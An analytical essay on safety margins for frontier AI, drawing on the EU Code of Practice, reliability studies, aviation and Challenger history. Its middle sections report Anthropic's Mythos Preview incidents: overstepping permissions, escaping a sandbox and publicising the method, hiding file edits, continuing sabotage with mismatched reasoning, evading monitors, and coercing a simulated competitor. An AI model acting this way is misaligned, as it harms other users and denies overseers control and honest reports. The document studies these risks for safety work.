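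CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, reflect the model's capabilities and be set in advance. Providers can choose how much risk is acceptable, but they are not supposed to change that level just before a release.

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires them to include a safety margin in this judgement. The margin has to be appropriate for the risk, and it has to take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

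- the source of the risk, for example if a model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example if testers have under-elicited the model or similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, for example if attackers find a way round them.

The first two areas correspond closely to growth and measurement error in the earlier formula. The formula has no term for safeguard failure because it was designed for the period before a model reaches a threshold. Once a model passes it, the developer relies on safeguards, and their failure may matter more than a few points of capability.

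For instance, a filter might stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. If attackers find a trick that gets 10 through instead of 1, they get ten times as much dangerous help. In the example where risk doubles every 5 points, that equals a capability rise of about 17 points, more than twice the whole margin of 7.33. A margin that allows only for growth and measurement error would be far too small to cover this.

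The Code does not set a numerical margin or specify whether the margin should grow or shrink as models improve. That depends on which of the three areas changes. For example, a safeguard that worked well against weaker attackers might need a larger margin if new AI tools made attackers more skilled.

The Code also requires providers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. If a company expects to reach the next tier in 6 to 12 months and needs 8 months to prepare its safeguards, it should start immediately, because even then the safeguards may not be ready in time.

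Providers also have to run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. In the Code, a trigger point is an occasion for testing, not a test result that starts a response. It can be a date, an amount of training compute, or a change in who has access to the model, how much computing it may do before answering, or what tools it can use. This range of triggers is broader than Anthropic's old rule about effective compute.

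The Code requires providers to review their whole framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model. That alone would be too slow, because a sixfold buffer would last only about ten months at the ninefold yearly growth mentioned earlier. But the Code also requires an earlier review if a provider has reasonable grounds to believe its framework is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become much less effective or a model's abilities have changed materially.

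### How companies and the AI Office apply the margin

The Code does not specify how wide safety margins must be, so its effect depends on what companies write in their frameworks and what the European AI Office, which oversees the rules, accepts. One item in METR's (2025) template for a framework that follows the Code is "Includes appropriate safety margins", which repeats the requirement without adding detail. A company could copy that item into its own framework without deciding how wide its margins should be.

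Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore not a reliable guide to how it applies the Code. That policy has no numerical buffer, but the company may still have a margin under EU law.

The AI Office can see more than the public because providers must give it access to their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The same applies to updates. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

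An official could check whether a margin is appropriate without a universal number, by asking how much the company expects its model to improve before the next assessment, how far off its earlier assessments were, and how often people have got past the safeguards. If a company's last three assessments each underestimated its models by about 5 points, it would struggle to defend allowing only 3 points for error in the next.

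## Does greater competence make failures rarer, worse, or both?

A developer who asks how wide a margin should be needs to know how often the system fails, and also how much harm follows when it does. A simple formula separates the parts:

risk = failure rate × severity × exposure

The failure rate is the share of tasks that go wrong. Severity is how much harm a failure does. Exposure is how much people use the system, how much access it has, and how little supervision it gets. Wider access also makes a given mistake more harmful, so anyone using the formula has to count access only once, under exposure.

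Failures have generally become rarer as AI systems have improved, though reliability has risen more slowly than test scores. People have also become more exposed to failures, because they give better systems more work and check it less. There is less evidence on whether failures have become more severe, and it is mixed.

Wider use and costlier mistakes can easily outweigh a lower failure rate. Suppose a company's coding agent completes 1,000 unchecked tasks a month and fails on 2 per cent of them, at an average cost of $100. The 20 failures cost $2,000. The company then buys a better agent that fails on only 0.5 per cent of tasks. Staff trust it with 3,000 unchecked tasks a month, and its mistakes cost $300 each because they take longer to find. The failure rate has fallen by three-quarters, but the 15 monthly failures now cost $4,500, more than double the earlier total.

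### How often do capable systems fail?

A model that has solved a problem once is capable of solving it, but may not do so reliably. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does what it is able to do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured capability and reliability in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

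The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent serves an airline's customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, and tested the models with reworded instructions, random tool failures and changed data formats. They then calculated twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong) and safety.

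One of the consistency metrics gives each task the following score, where p is the share of attempts that succeeded:

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if all five attempts succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do. Every model scored low, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their attempts vary more.

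The formula may explain part of this result, because a model that fails all five attempts is perfectly consistent and so also scores 1. A weak model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and always fails the rest would get the top score, while a strong one that solved every task four times out of five would get 0.36. Most people would still prefer the strong model, but they would find it harder to predict which of its attempts needed checking, which matters when deciding how much supervision to remove.

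Other parts of reliability improved more. Newer models were better at estimating their own chances of success, and most models handled tool failures well. Many still did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. Rabanser and colleagues found that it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, and that it lagged behind accuracy on both.

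The safety results were more encouraging. On τ-bench, the researchers counted how often an agent broke rules, such as those requiring it to check a customer's identity or charge the right amount. The most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind.

This is fairly good evidence that the failure rate falls with competence when exposure stays the same, since every model had the same tools and the same customers. It is weaker evidence about severity, because the harm an agent can do in a simulated airline office is limited, however capable it is. The scoring also compresses differences in severity by giving a severe violation a weight of 1 and a minor one a weight of 0.25. An agent that commits minor violations in 10 per cent of tasks gets a risk of 0.025, and one that commits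 severe violations in 2 per cent gets 0.02, which looks slightly safer. If a severe violation does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, the second agent is 20 times as dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues partly guard against this by reporting safety separately, so that good scores on other measures cannot hide a rare disaster.

Even a system that rarely fails on a single attempt can have a high chance of failing at least once over many attempts. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of answering a question wrongly each time, and its errors are independent, a business that asks the question every day for 30 days has about a 45 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

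Exposure therefore affects which measure of reliability matters. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person approves its work. The same agent would be unacceptable working alone.

### Are the remaining errors random?

Two systems with the same failure rate can need very different safeguards. If a model gives a wrong answer at random 2 per cent of the time, the user can ask three times and take the majority answer. The chance that at least two answers are wrong is about 0.12 per cent. But if the model always gets the same 2 per cent of questions wrong, asking again does not help, and everyone who asks one of those questions gets a wrong answer.

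Models make some random errors. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed the records of 22 models that had each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. In 22.5 per cent of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, and in 65 per cent it failed every time. These counts imply that about 15 per cent of all failed attempts came from a model that succeeded at the same task on another attempt.

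Lee also found that these failures usually built up gradually. Attempts that would fail looked much like successful ones for the first half of the task, then drifted away from the tools that successful attempts tended to use. One unusual choice of tool raised the chance of another by about 23 percentage points. Lee estimates that if the third of attempts that had drifted furthest were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 points. Monitoring for this drift creates a margin within the task, because it triggers a response before the agent has failed.

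Lee concludes that greater capability alone cannot make agents reliable. The study doesn't really test that claim, because it compares a model's good and bad attempts, not weaker models with stronger ones. Rabanser and colleagues did compare models of different sizes, and their results suggest that larger ones vary more from one attempt to the next. But their consistency score doesn't separate varied successes from varied failures. Whether errors become more or less systematic as models grow is still unknown. This matters to developers who rely on a second copy of the same model to catch the first one's mistakes, because both copies would tend to make the same systematic errors.

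### The mountain guide

In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in a *System Card* (2026), a report on what a new model can do and how it behaved in tests. Anthropic called it the company's best-aligned model so far on almost every available measure, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the developer intended. But Anthropic also believed that the model probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software, the company gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive work.

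Anthropic compared the model to a mountain guide to explain how both claims could be true. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to the most remote and dangerous parts of the mountain.

Suppose a beginner guide has an accident on 1 in 1,000 easy climbs and 1 in 50 hard ones, while an expert has one on 1 in 2,000 easy climbs and 1 in 200 hard ones. The expert is safer on both, but if the beginner leads only easy climbs and the expert only hard ones, the expert's clients are five times as likely to have an accident. To judge whether a guide or a model has become safer, people have to compare failure rates on the same tasks and treat the move to harder tasks as a change in exposure.

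Anthropic gave three ways that greater capability increased the risk. A more capable model can do more severe harm when it acts on a bad intention or badly misunderstands a request. It often chooses methods that are harder for an ordinary user to follow, so a casual check is less likely to catch a mistake. It can also do useful work with more independence and more powerful tools, which gives users a reason to supervise it less. The second and third increase exposure, and a mistake that nobody notices can also become more severe over time.

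The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* covers only the first of the three, that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. In the comparison with the guide, most of the extra danger comes from where the clients go, and they could choose an easier climb.

### What went wrong inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff saw a few dozen significant incidents while using Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test that was no longer producing useful results. The model stopped every similar test on the server, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, a simulated user asked it to escape from a sandbox (a closed computer environment) and message the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its method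 on several public websites without being asked.

A few incidents involved concealment. One early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits would not appear in the project's history. Anthropic put the frequency of such behaviour at less than 0.001 per cent of interactions. Attempts to get round a restriction were more common, but still occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs the company monitored.

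Even at 0.01 per cent, a system that produced a million outputs a day would try to get round a restriction about 100 times a day. Anthropic noted that the attempts it detected were never subtle and often failed. A more skilled model might make the same number of attempts but succeed more often, and then its failure rate would look unchanged while its failures became more severe.

The early versions behind the worst incidents were already less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous leading model, so failures seem to have become both rarer and worse. But Anthropic had also given the new model broader access and less frequent supervision than its predecessors. Opus 4.6 may or may not have been able to do similar damage with the same freedom. The incidents show that risk can rise while behaviour improves, but not how much of the rise came from more severe failures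 and how much from the broader access and reduced supervision.

Anthropic had tried to find such problems beforehand by holding a new model back from general internal use for 24 hours, which it had never done before, while several teams tested it. The teams found no sign of consistent bad goals, but they missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model for long, varied tasks. The company admitted that it hadn't known how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

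Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the card, rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, testing and security. In about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical fault let the software that scored the model's work see the model's private written reasoning. A model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing. Anthropic did not know whether this had happened.

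Mythos Preview showed small signs of being better than earlier models at hiding its work. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time when it wrote out long reasoning, whereas earlier models almost never succeeded. Anthropic noted that success was still rare, and that the test might be unrealistically hard because the instructions for the secret task were in plain view.

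Anthropic did not think its process errors created a significant safety risk for a model at this level, but it said the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models. This is a good reason to widen the part of the margin that covers human error, which engineers have long included in safety factors. If Anthropic's staff keep making mistakes at the same rate while each mistake can do ten times as much harm, the company needs either a wider margin or a tenth as many mistakes.

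### How much can severity and exposure grow?

A lower failure rate leaves room for severity and exposure to increase before total risk does. If the old rate was r and the new one is r′, risk rises only when severity × exposure grows by more than this factor:

r/r′

Anthropic built a test that allows a rough calculation. A model is partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects, with little time and no way to ask a person for help. These conditions push it towards destructive actions, such as disrupting another user's work. It can also fail by giving up before it has looked for a safe solution. In the system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview took destructive action 0.3 per cent of the time and was ineffective a further 0.5 per cent, for a total failure rate of 0.8 per cent.

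*Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card that includes the numbers on its charts, gives total failure rates of 25 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6. The fall to 0.8 per cent is about 31-fold from Opus 4.5 and about tenfold from Opus 4.6. In each comparison, risk would still rise if severity × exposure grew by a larger factor than the failure rate fell.

The table shows what happens to risk for several combinations. A value of 1 means no change.

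| Growth in severity | Growth in exposure | Risk compared with Opus 4.5 | Risk compared with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 3.2 | 9.8 |

Exposure could plausibly grow tenfold. A team might give an agent 100 tasks a day and carefully check half of them, leaving 50 unchecked. If it then gives a better agent 400 tasks a day and checks a tenth, 360 go unchecked. Exposure has grown 7.2-fold, even before the agent gets access to anything new. If the failure rate has fallen 31-fold, severity would have to grow more than 4.3-fold for the risk to rise. If the rate has fallen tenfold, severity would only have to grow about 1.4-fold.

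The 31-fold figure is uncertain, however, because the totals include failures in which the model gave up too early, which usually do little harm. Even if every failure of the older models was destructive, the rate of destructive action fell at most about 83-fold relative to Opus 4.5, from 25 to 0.3 per cent, and about 27-fold relative to Opus 4.6. If the older models mostly failed by giving up, the real fall was much smaller, leaving much less room for more exposure.

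Another of Anthropic's tests suggests a smaller improvement. The company took records of real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that point, and let each model choose the next action. In sessions from Opus 4.6, that model chose a destructive action again in roughly 40 to 48 per cent of cases, according to *Section 4a*, and Mythos Preview did so in about 15 per cent, a threefold improvement. With a break-even point of three, the team in the example would face about 2.4 times as much risk as before, even if severity hadn't changed.

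Neither test settles the matter, because the first takes place in a simulated environment built to tempt the model and the second starts from moments when something was about to go wrong. Anthropic warned that the size of the difference in the second test depended heavily on which model's sessions it used. A developer therefore doesn't know whether it can safely accept a threefold or a thirtyfold increase in severity × exposure, and the cautious choice is to plan for the lower figure.

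The calculation can guide how quickly a developer relaxes an agent's permissions. If the developer is confident that the failure rate has fallen tenfold, and thinks each failure might do up to five times as much harm, it can double the agent's exposure without increasing the risk. To lower the risk, it would have to increase exposure by less. The calculation does not justify moving the trigger for dangerous capabilities closer to the threshold, because a model that rarely makes mistakes may still help an attacker who asks it to.

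### Does better judgement limit the damage?

A more competent system might also do less harm when it fails, although the argument so far has treated severity as rising with capability. A good driver has fewer accidents and also brakes sooner, which makes the accidents less serious. Similarly, a capable agent might make a backup before deleting files, or notice its mistake and report it immediately.

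Some of Anthropic's evidence supports this. The final version of Mythos Preview still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake, but the company did not see it repeat the earlier versions' severe misbehaviour. In automated test conversations, the final version never took a seriously destructive action without telling the user about it. Early disclosure makes failures less severe because people can often repair damage they know about.

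Targeted training probably contributed to that improvement. After the early incidents, Anthropic added practice tasks that penalised a model for exceeding its permissions or destroying other people's work. Some tasks began after the mistake had happened, and rewarded the model for admitting it and not making things worse. Anthropic avoided copying the settings of the original incidents, so any better behaviour in similar settings would have to come from the model generalising what it had learned.

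However, Anthropic reported that destructive actions by Mythos Preview were unusually rare but tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models. Researchers examined the model's internal activity during some of its worst actions and found patterns associated with breaking rules, security risks and concealment. The model often seems to have represented an action as forbidden while taking it, so better judgement alone may not limit the damage.

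The model also behaved worse from unusual starting points. In one outside test, it had to continue a session in which it appeared to have already begun undermining safety research. In figures that *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes from the card, the later version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its actions did not match its written reasoning 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for Opus 4.6. If the 65 per cent applies to the later version, hidden sabotage occurred in about 4.6 per cent of all cases, roughly 30 times as often as with Opus 4.6. The model did not start any such sabotage unprompted, so the result concerns what happens after something else has gone wrong.

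Instructions mattered too. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an early version in charge of a simulated business and told it to pursue a single goal. The model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Opus 4.6 did nothing like this in the same simulation.

Better judgement can clearly reduce severity in situations a developer has trained for. It would be unwise to rely on this in situations nobody foresaw, which much of a safety margin exists to cover. None of these tests measured the average harm per failure, so the break-even calculation also lacks a figure for severity. In keeping with this uncertainty, Anthropic urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that would be hard to reverse. That advice limits severity by restricting what the model can affect,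 so it works even if the model's judgement is poor.

### Has the pattern continued?

The failure rate has not fallen steadily across Anthropic's later models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, and behaved about as well as Mythos Preview. In the *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company rated the new model's behaviour as roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, although the new model was more powerful.

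Risk followed capability more closely for Claude Sonnet 5, a less powerful model released in the same month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. It was also the most capable Sonnet so far. The next release, Claude Opus 5, was no more capable overall than Fable 5, and Anthropic reported no new worrying features in its alignment in the model's *System Card* (2026).

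In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In tests, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5, but better than Mythos 5. The company attributed the higher rating to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. In April, it had instead cited greater capability and wider use.

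The new model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks undetected. The company considered this weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. If so, the measured failure rate would become less trustworthy while also becoming more important.

These ratings all come from one company, which uses words such as "low" without giving numbers, so a change from "very low" to "low" could mean a doubling of risk or a tenfold increase. The ratings also do not separate severity from exposure. They support the claim that better behaviour does not guarantee lower risk, but they don't establish that every more capable model will be more dangerous.

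Because its model had become better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for the filters that block dangerous requests to Fable 5.1, which meant they would also block some harmless ones. Fable 5.1 is the public version of the model, and Mythos 5.1 is the same model with less strict filters. Anthropic had also made the filters more accurate, so they still blocked fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's filters had at launch.

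## Does a good record justify a narrower margin?

Anthropic measured most of its failure rates in situations designed to provoke them, but most people judge an AI system by its record in ordinary work and supervise it less if nothing goes wrong. This can be reasonable, but a record supports a narrower safety margin only for the kinds of failure it was long enough to reveal, and only while the system and its tasks stay much the same.

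### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent tasks without a failure. If its chance of failing at each task is π, the chance of a clean record is (1 − π)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest plausible failure rate by setting that chance equal to 5 per cent and solving for π, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains for medical trials:

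π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and use it when a trial has found no cases of a side effect. After 3,000 clean tasks, the agent's failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were higher, the agent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure.

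A rate of 0.1 per cent may still be too high. A company that gives the agent 3,000 tasks a day could have three failures a day, and it would need 3 million tasks without a failure to show that the rate was below one in a million. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe this problem for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Confidence in a very low failure rate may require more failure-free driving than is feasible. To show directly that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need 300 million miles without one. Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020.

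Confidence in very high levels of safety must therefore come partly from evidence other than safe operation, such as analysis of the design. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) traces this argument to debates about civil aviation in the 1990s. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with limited use and relies on each safe stage to justify the next. By the rule of three, if each stage is as long as the whole record before it, the evidence is consistent with about three failures in the next stage, however long the record is. The approach makes sense when the company could tolerate three failures.

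The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises doctors not to conclude that a treatment is harmless just because a study detected no harm, and to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a monitor catches only half of an agent's failures, 3,000 apparently clean tasks support an upper limit of 0.2 per cent on the failure rate instead of 0.1 per cent.

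### When the record stops applying

Suppose that 2,900 of the agent's 3,000 tasks were small software repairs and 100 were changes to a live database. The clean record supports an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on its overall failure rate, but only about 3 per cent on its failure rate for database changes. If the company now wants to use the agent mainly for databases, the 3 per cent limit is the relevant one.

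Repetition causes a similar problem. A developer might run 30 different tests 100 times each and count 3,000 successes. If the agent's errors are systematic, so that it always passes or always fails a given test, the developer has evidence from only 30 tasks, and the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is about 10 per cent.

Engineers have the same difficulty when they move an existing product into a new setting. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a recommendation that software with either of the two most demanding safety ratings should have a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. An AI service that changes its model, instructions or tools every few weeks would have trouble meeting the last condition.

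A long record can even make estimates less accurate after the system changes. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) points out that the more data engineers have on an old system, the more slowly their estimate moves towards the new system's true failure rate. Suppose an old agent failed 10 times in 10,000 tasks and its replacement fails 10 times in its first 1,000. A developer who pools the results gets a failure rate of 0.18 per cent, although the new agent is failing on 1 per cent of tasks. If the old record had been only 1 failure in 1,000 tasks, the pooled estimate would be 0.55 per cent, which is closer to the new agent's rate. The paper recommends asking experts how much the change is likely to have affected reliability, instead of treating old data as though it described the new system.

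Rare, severe failures are the hardest to rule out. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of causing $1 million of damage, the average cost is $100 a task. Yet the agent has a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 tasks without such a failure. Its owner would then see an excellent record and might well stop checking its work.

### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

In 1953, US regulators began requiring airliners with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, so that if an engine failed, the plane would not have to fly for long without it. A shorter limit meant a wider safety margin. In 1964, the regulators exempted planes with three engines but kept the rule for planes with two.

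The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) and *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describe how the agency relaxed the limit in steps as jet engines became more reliable. The FAA allowed 75 minutes on Caribbean routes in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute route. The 2007 rule allowed still longer diversions in certain regions.

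The table shows the main requirements. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the engines fail independently and the first one always fails at the farthest permitted point from an airport.

| Limit in minutes | Highest rate of engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience with the aircraft | Chance of losing both engines, per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.05 | 12 months | 1 in 100 million |
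| 180 | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes | 1 in 420 million |
| 207 | 0.01 (2007 rule) | Current approval for 180 minutes | 1 in 1.4 billion |

The shutdown rate is averaged over 12 months across all aircraft worldwide with the same airframe and engines. The FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before it assessed a combination. A manufacturer whose engines met the 0.05 standard but not the 0.02 one also had to list corrections that would bring the rate to 0.02. The aircraft needed at least three independent sources of electricity, and its cargo fire protection had to last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes.

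The margin in minutes narrowed at each step, but the calculated risk fell. Both engines have to fail for the plane to lose all thrust, so the risk rises with the square of the shutdown rate but only in proportion to the length of the diversion. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) proposed a risk model that squares the rate for this reason. If engines fail half as often, a plane can fly four times as long on one engine at the same risk.

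The FAA could also measure the relevant risk indirectly. *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (FAA, 1985) set a target of no more than a 1 in 100 million chance per hour of losing both engines from independent causes. To demonstrate that directly, airlines would have had to fly 300 million hours without a double failure. But single shutdowns are common enough to count. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, about five occur in 250,000 engine-hours. The evidence for narrowing the margin was therefore a count of single shutdowns, combined with an explanation of how they could lead to the loss of both engines.

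The weak point was the assumption that engines fail independently. In 1983, a twin-engine airliner landed without power in North America because it had taken on too little fuel. In 2001, another landed without power on an island in the eastern Atlantic after its crew failed to realise that it was leaking fuel. An excellent record of engine reliability gives no protection when both engines run out of fuel. The FAA called the safe landings extremely lucky, and its 2007 rule required a low-fuel alert while a plane still had enough fuel to divert.

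The FAA kept monitoring engine shutdown rates and could shorten an airline's permitted diversion time or withdraw its approval. Before acting, it looked for a common cause or a persistent problem rather than relying on the rate alone, because one shutdown could put a small airline over the limit. For example, a fleet of ten aircraft that flew 73,000 engine-hours in a year would have a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours after a single shutdown.

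The policy limited the risk of each flight, but not the total risk across all flights. Extended twin-engine flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month worldwide in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, at least a 30-fold increase, while engine shutdown rates roughly halved. If the flights were otherwise similar, the chance of both engines failing on any one flight fell to about a quarter, but the expected number of double failures still rose more than sevenfold.

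### How the space shuttle's record misled NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. Gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights too, and officials took the safe return of those shuttles as evidence that the damage was acceptable.

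On one of those flights, the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until engineers cut it to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". The physicist Richard Feynman called this a strange use of the term in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident. If engineers design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and there was no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing.

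Feynman pointed out that the O-rings were not meant to erode. The damage varied from flight to flight for reasons NASA did not understand, so it could have been three times as deep on the next flight. NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but some of the data used to build it were twice or half the predicted values. Feynman compared relying on past flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

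The record would have been weak evidence even without the erosion. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. By the exact version of the rule of three, the 24 successful flights before it show only that the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight was below about 12 per cent. NASA's managers put that chance at around 1 in 100,000, while the working engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. Demonstrating the managers' figure would take about 300,000 flights without a loss.

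Feynman found that standards for the shuttle's main engines had also slipped. At first, NASA approved a part for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. For some turbine blades, it later set the limit at 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, the point at which the earliest known cracks had been found. It also stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a complete fracture, so no engine had failed by its definition.

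The FAA treated each engine shutdown as a fault to explain and correct, while NASA took partial damage as proof that its parts had strength to spare. AI developers face the same choice when an agent tries to delete a live database and a permission block stops it. The block worked, which is a good reason to keep it. But a developer would repeat NASA's mistake if it recorded the incident as another safe day and then used its run of safe days to justify removing the block.

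### Does a new model inherit its predecessors' record?

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it drew part of its evidence from older models. It argued in its risk update that none of its earlier leading models was good enough at deception to hide harmful goals reliably across so much use, so it would have expected to see warning signs if any had consistently pursued such goals. It had seen none, which suggested that its way of developing models tends not to produce dangerous goals and that a new model developed similarly would probably not have them either.

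Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was further ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors. It still considered the argument valid partial evidence, because the aspects of development most relevant to alignment had enough in common across models. The company also said the pattern could break if somebody had corrupted the training data, or if a model avoided acting on its goals for many months for fear of being caught. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that models no more capable than Opus 4.6 could follow such a strategy without a slip giving them away.

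The argument from a good record gets weaker as models get better at concealment, because it depends on people noticing bad behaviour. Suppose monitors would catch 90 per cent of an older model's serious misbehaviour but only 10 per cent of a newer one's. A clean record over 3,000 tasks would put an upper limit of about 0.11 per cent on the older model's rate of serious misbehaviour, and 1 per cent on the newer one's. So greater capability makes the old model's record a worse guide to the new model, and may also make the new model's own record less informative.

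Millions of conversations with one model are good evidence about that model, but each model is only one trial of the way a company develops its models. If a company had released ten models and none had dangerous goals, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its methods produced such a model less than about 26 per cent of the time. Successive models also share data and methods, so ten of them may amount to fewer than ten independent trials.

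Besides continuity, Anthropic relied on monitoring during training, tests of the new model and controls on its use. It had also deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily create consistent or subtle misalignment. These experiments are useful because they test the development process directly. But they used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic acknowledged that the gap in capability between those models and Mythos Preview significantly limited how far the results applied.

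### Why do users give agents more freedom?

Users also give an agent more freedom as they gain experience with it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, or users can let it approve its own actions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything about 20 per cent of the time, rising to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

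Some of this trust is reasonable. Fifty sessions without a serious failure put an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the failure rate per session, and 750 lower that bound to about 0.4 per cent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, which suggests many were still watching but had stopped approving every step.

In the same research, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better capabilities were not its only cause. If users had been responding to measured improvements in safety, their behaviour would probably have changed more sharply when a new model arrived.

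There is stronger evidence of habit in how users answer permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approve 97 per cent of them. The figure is ambiguous by itself, since most requests are probably harmless and users could be rejecting only the dangerous ones. But a user who rejected 3 per cent at random would have the same approval rate and would let through 97 per cent of the dangerous requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A user in that state might miss failures, and the resulting clean record would mean little.

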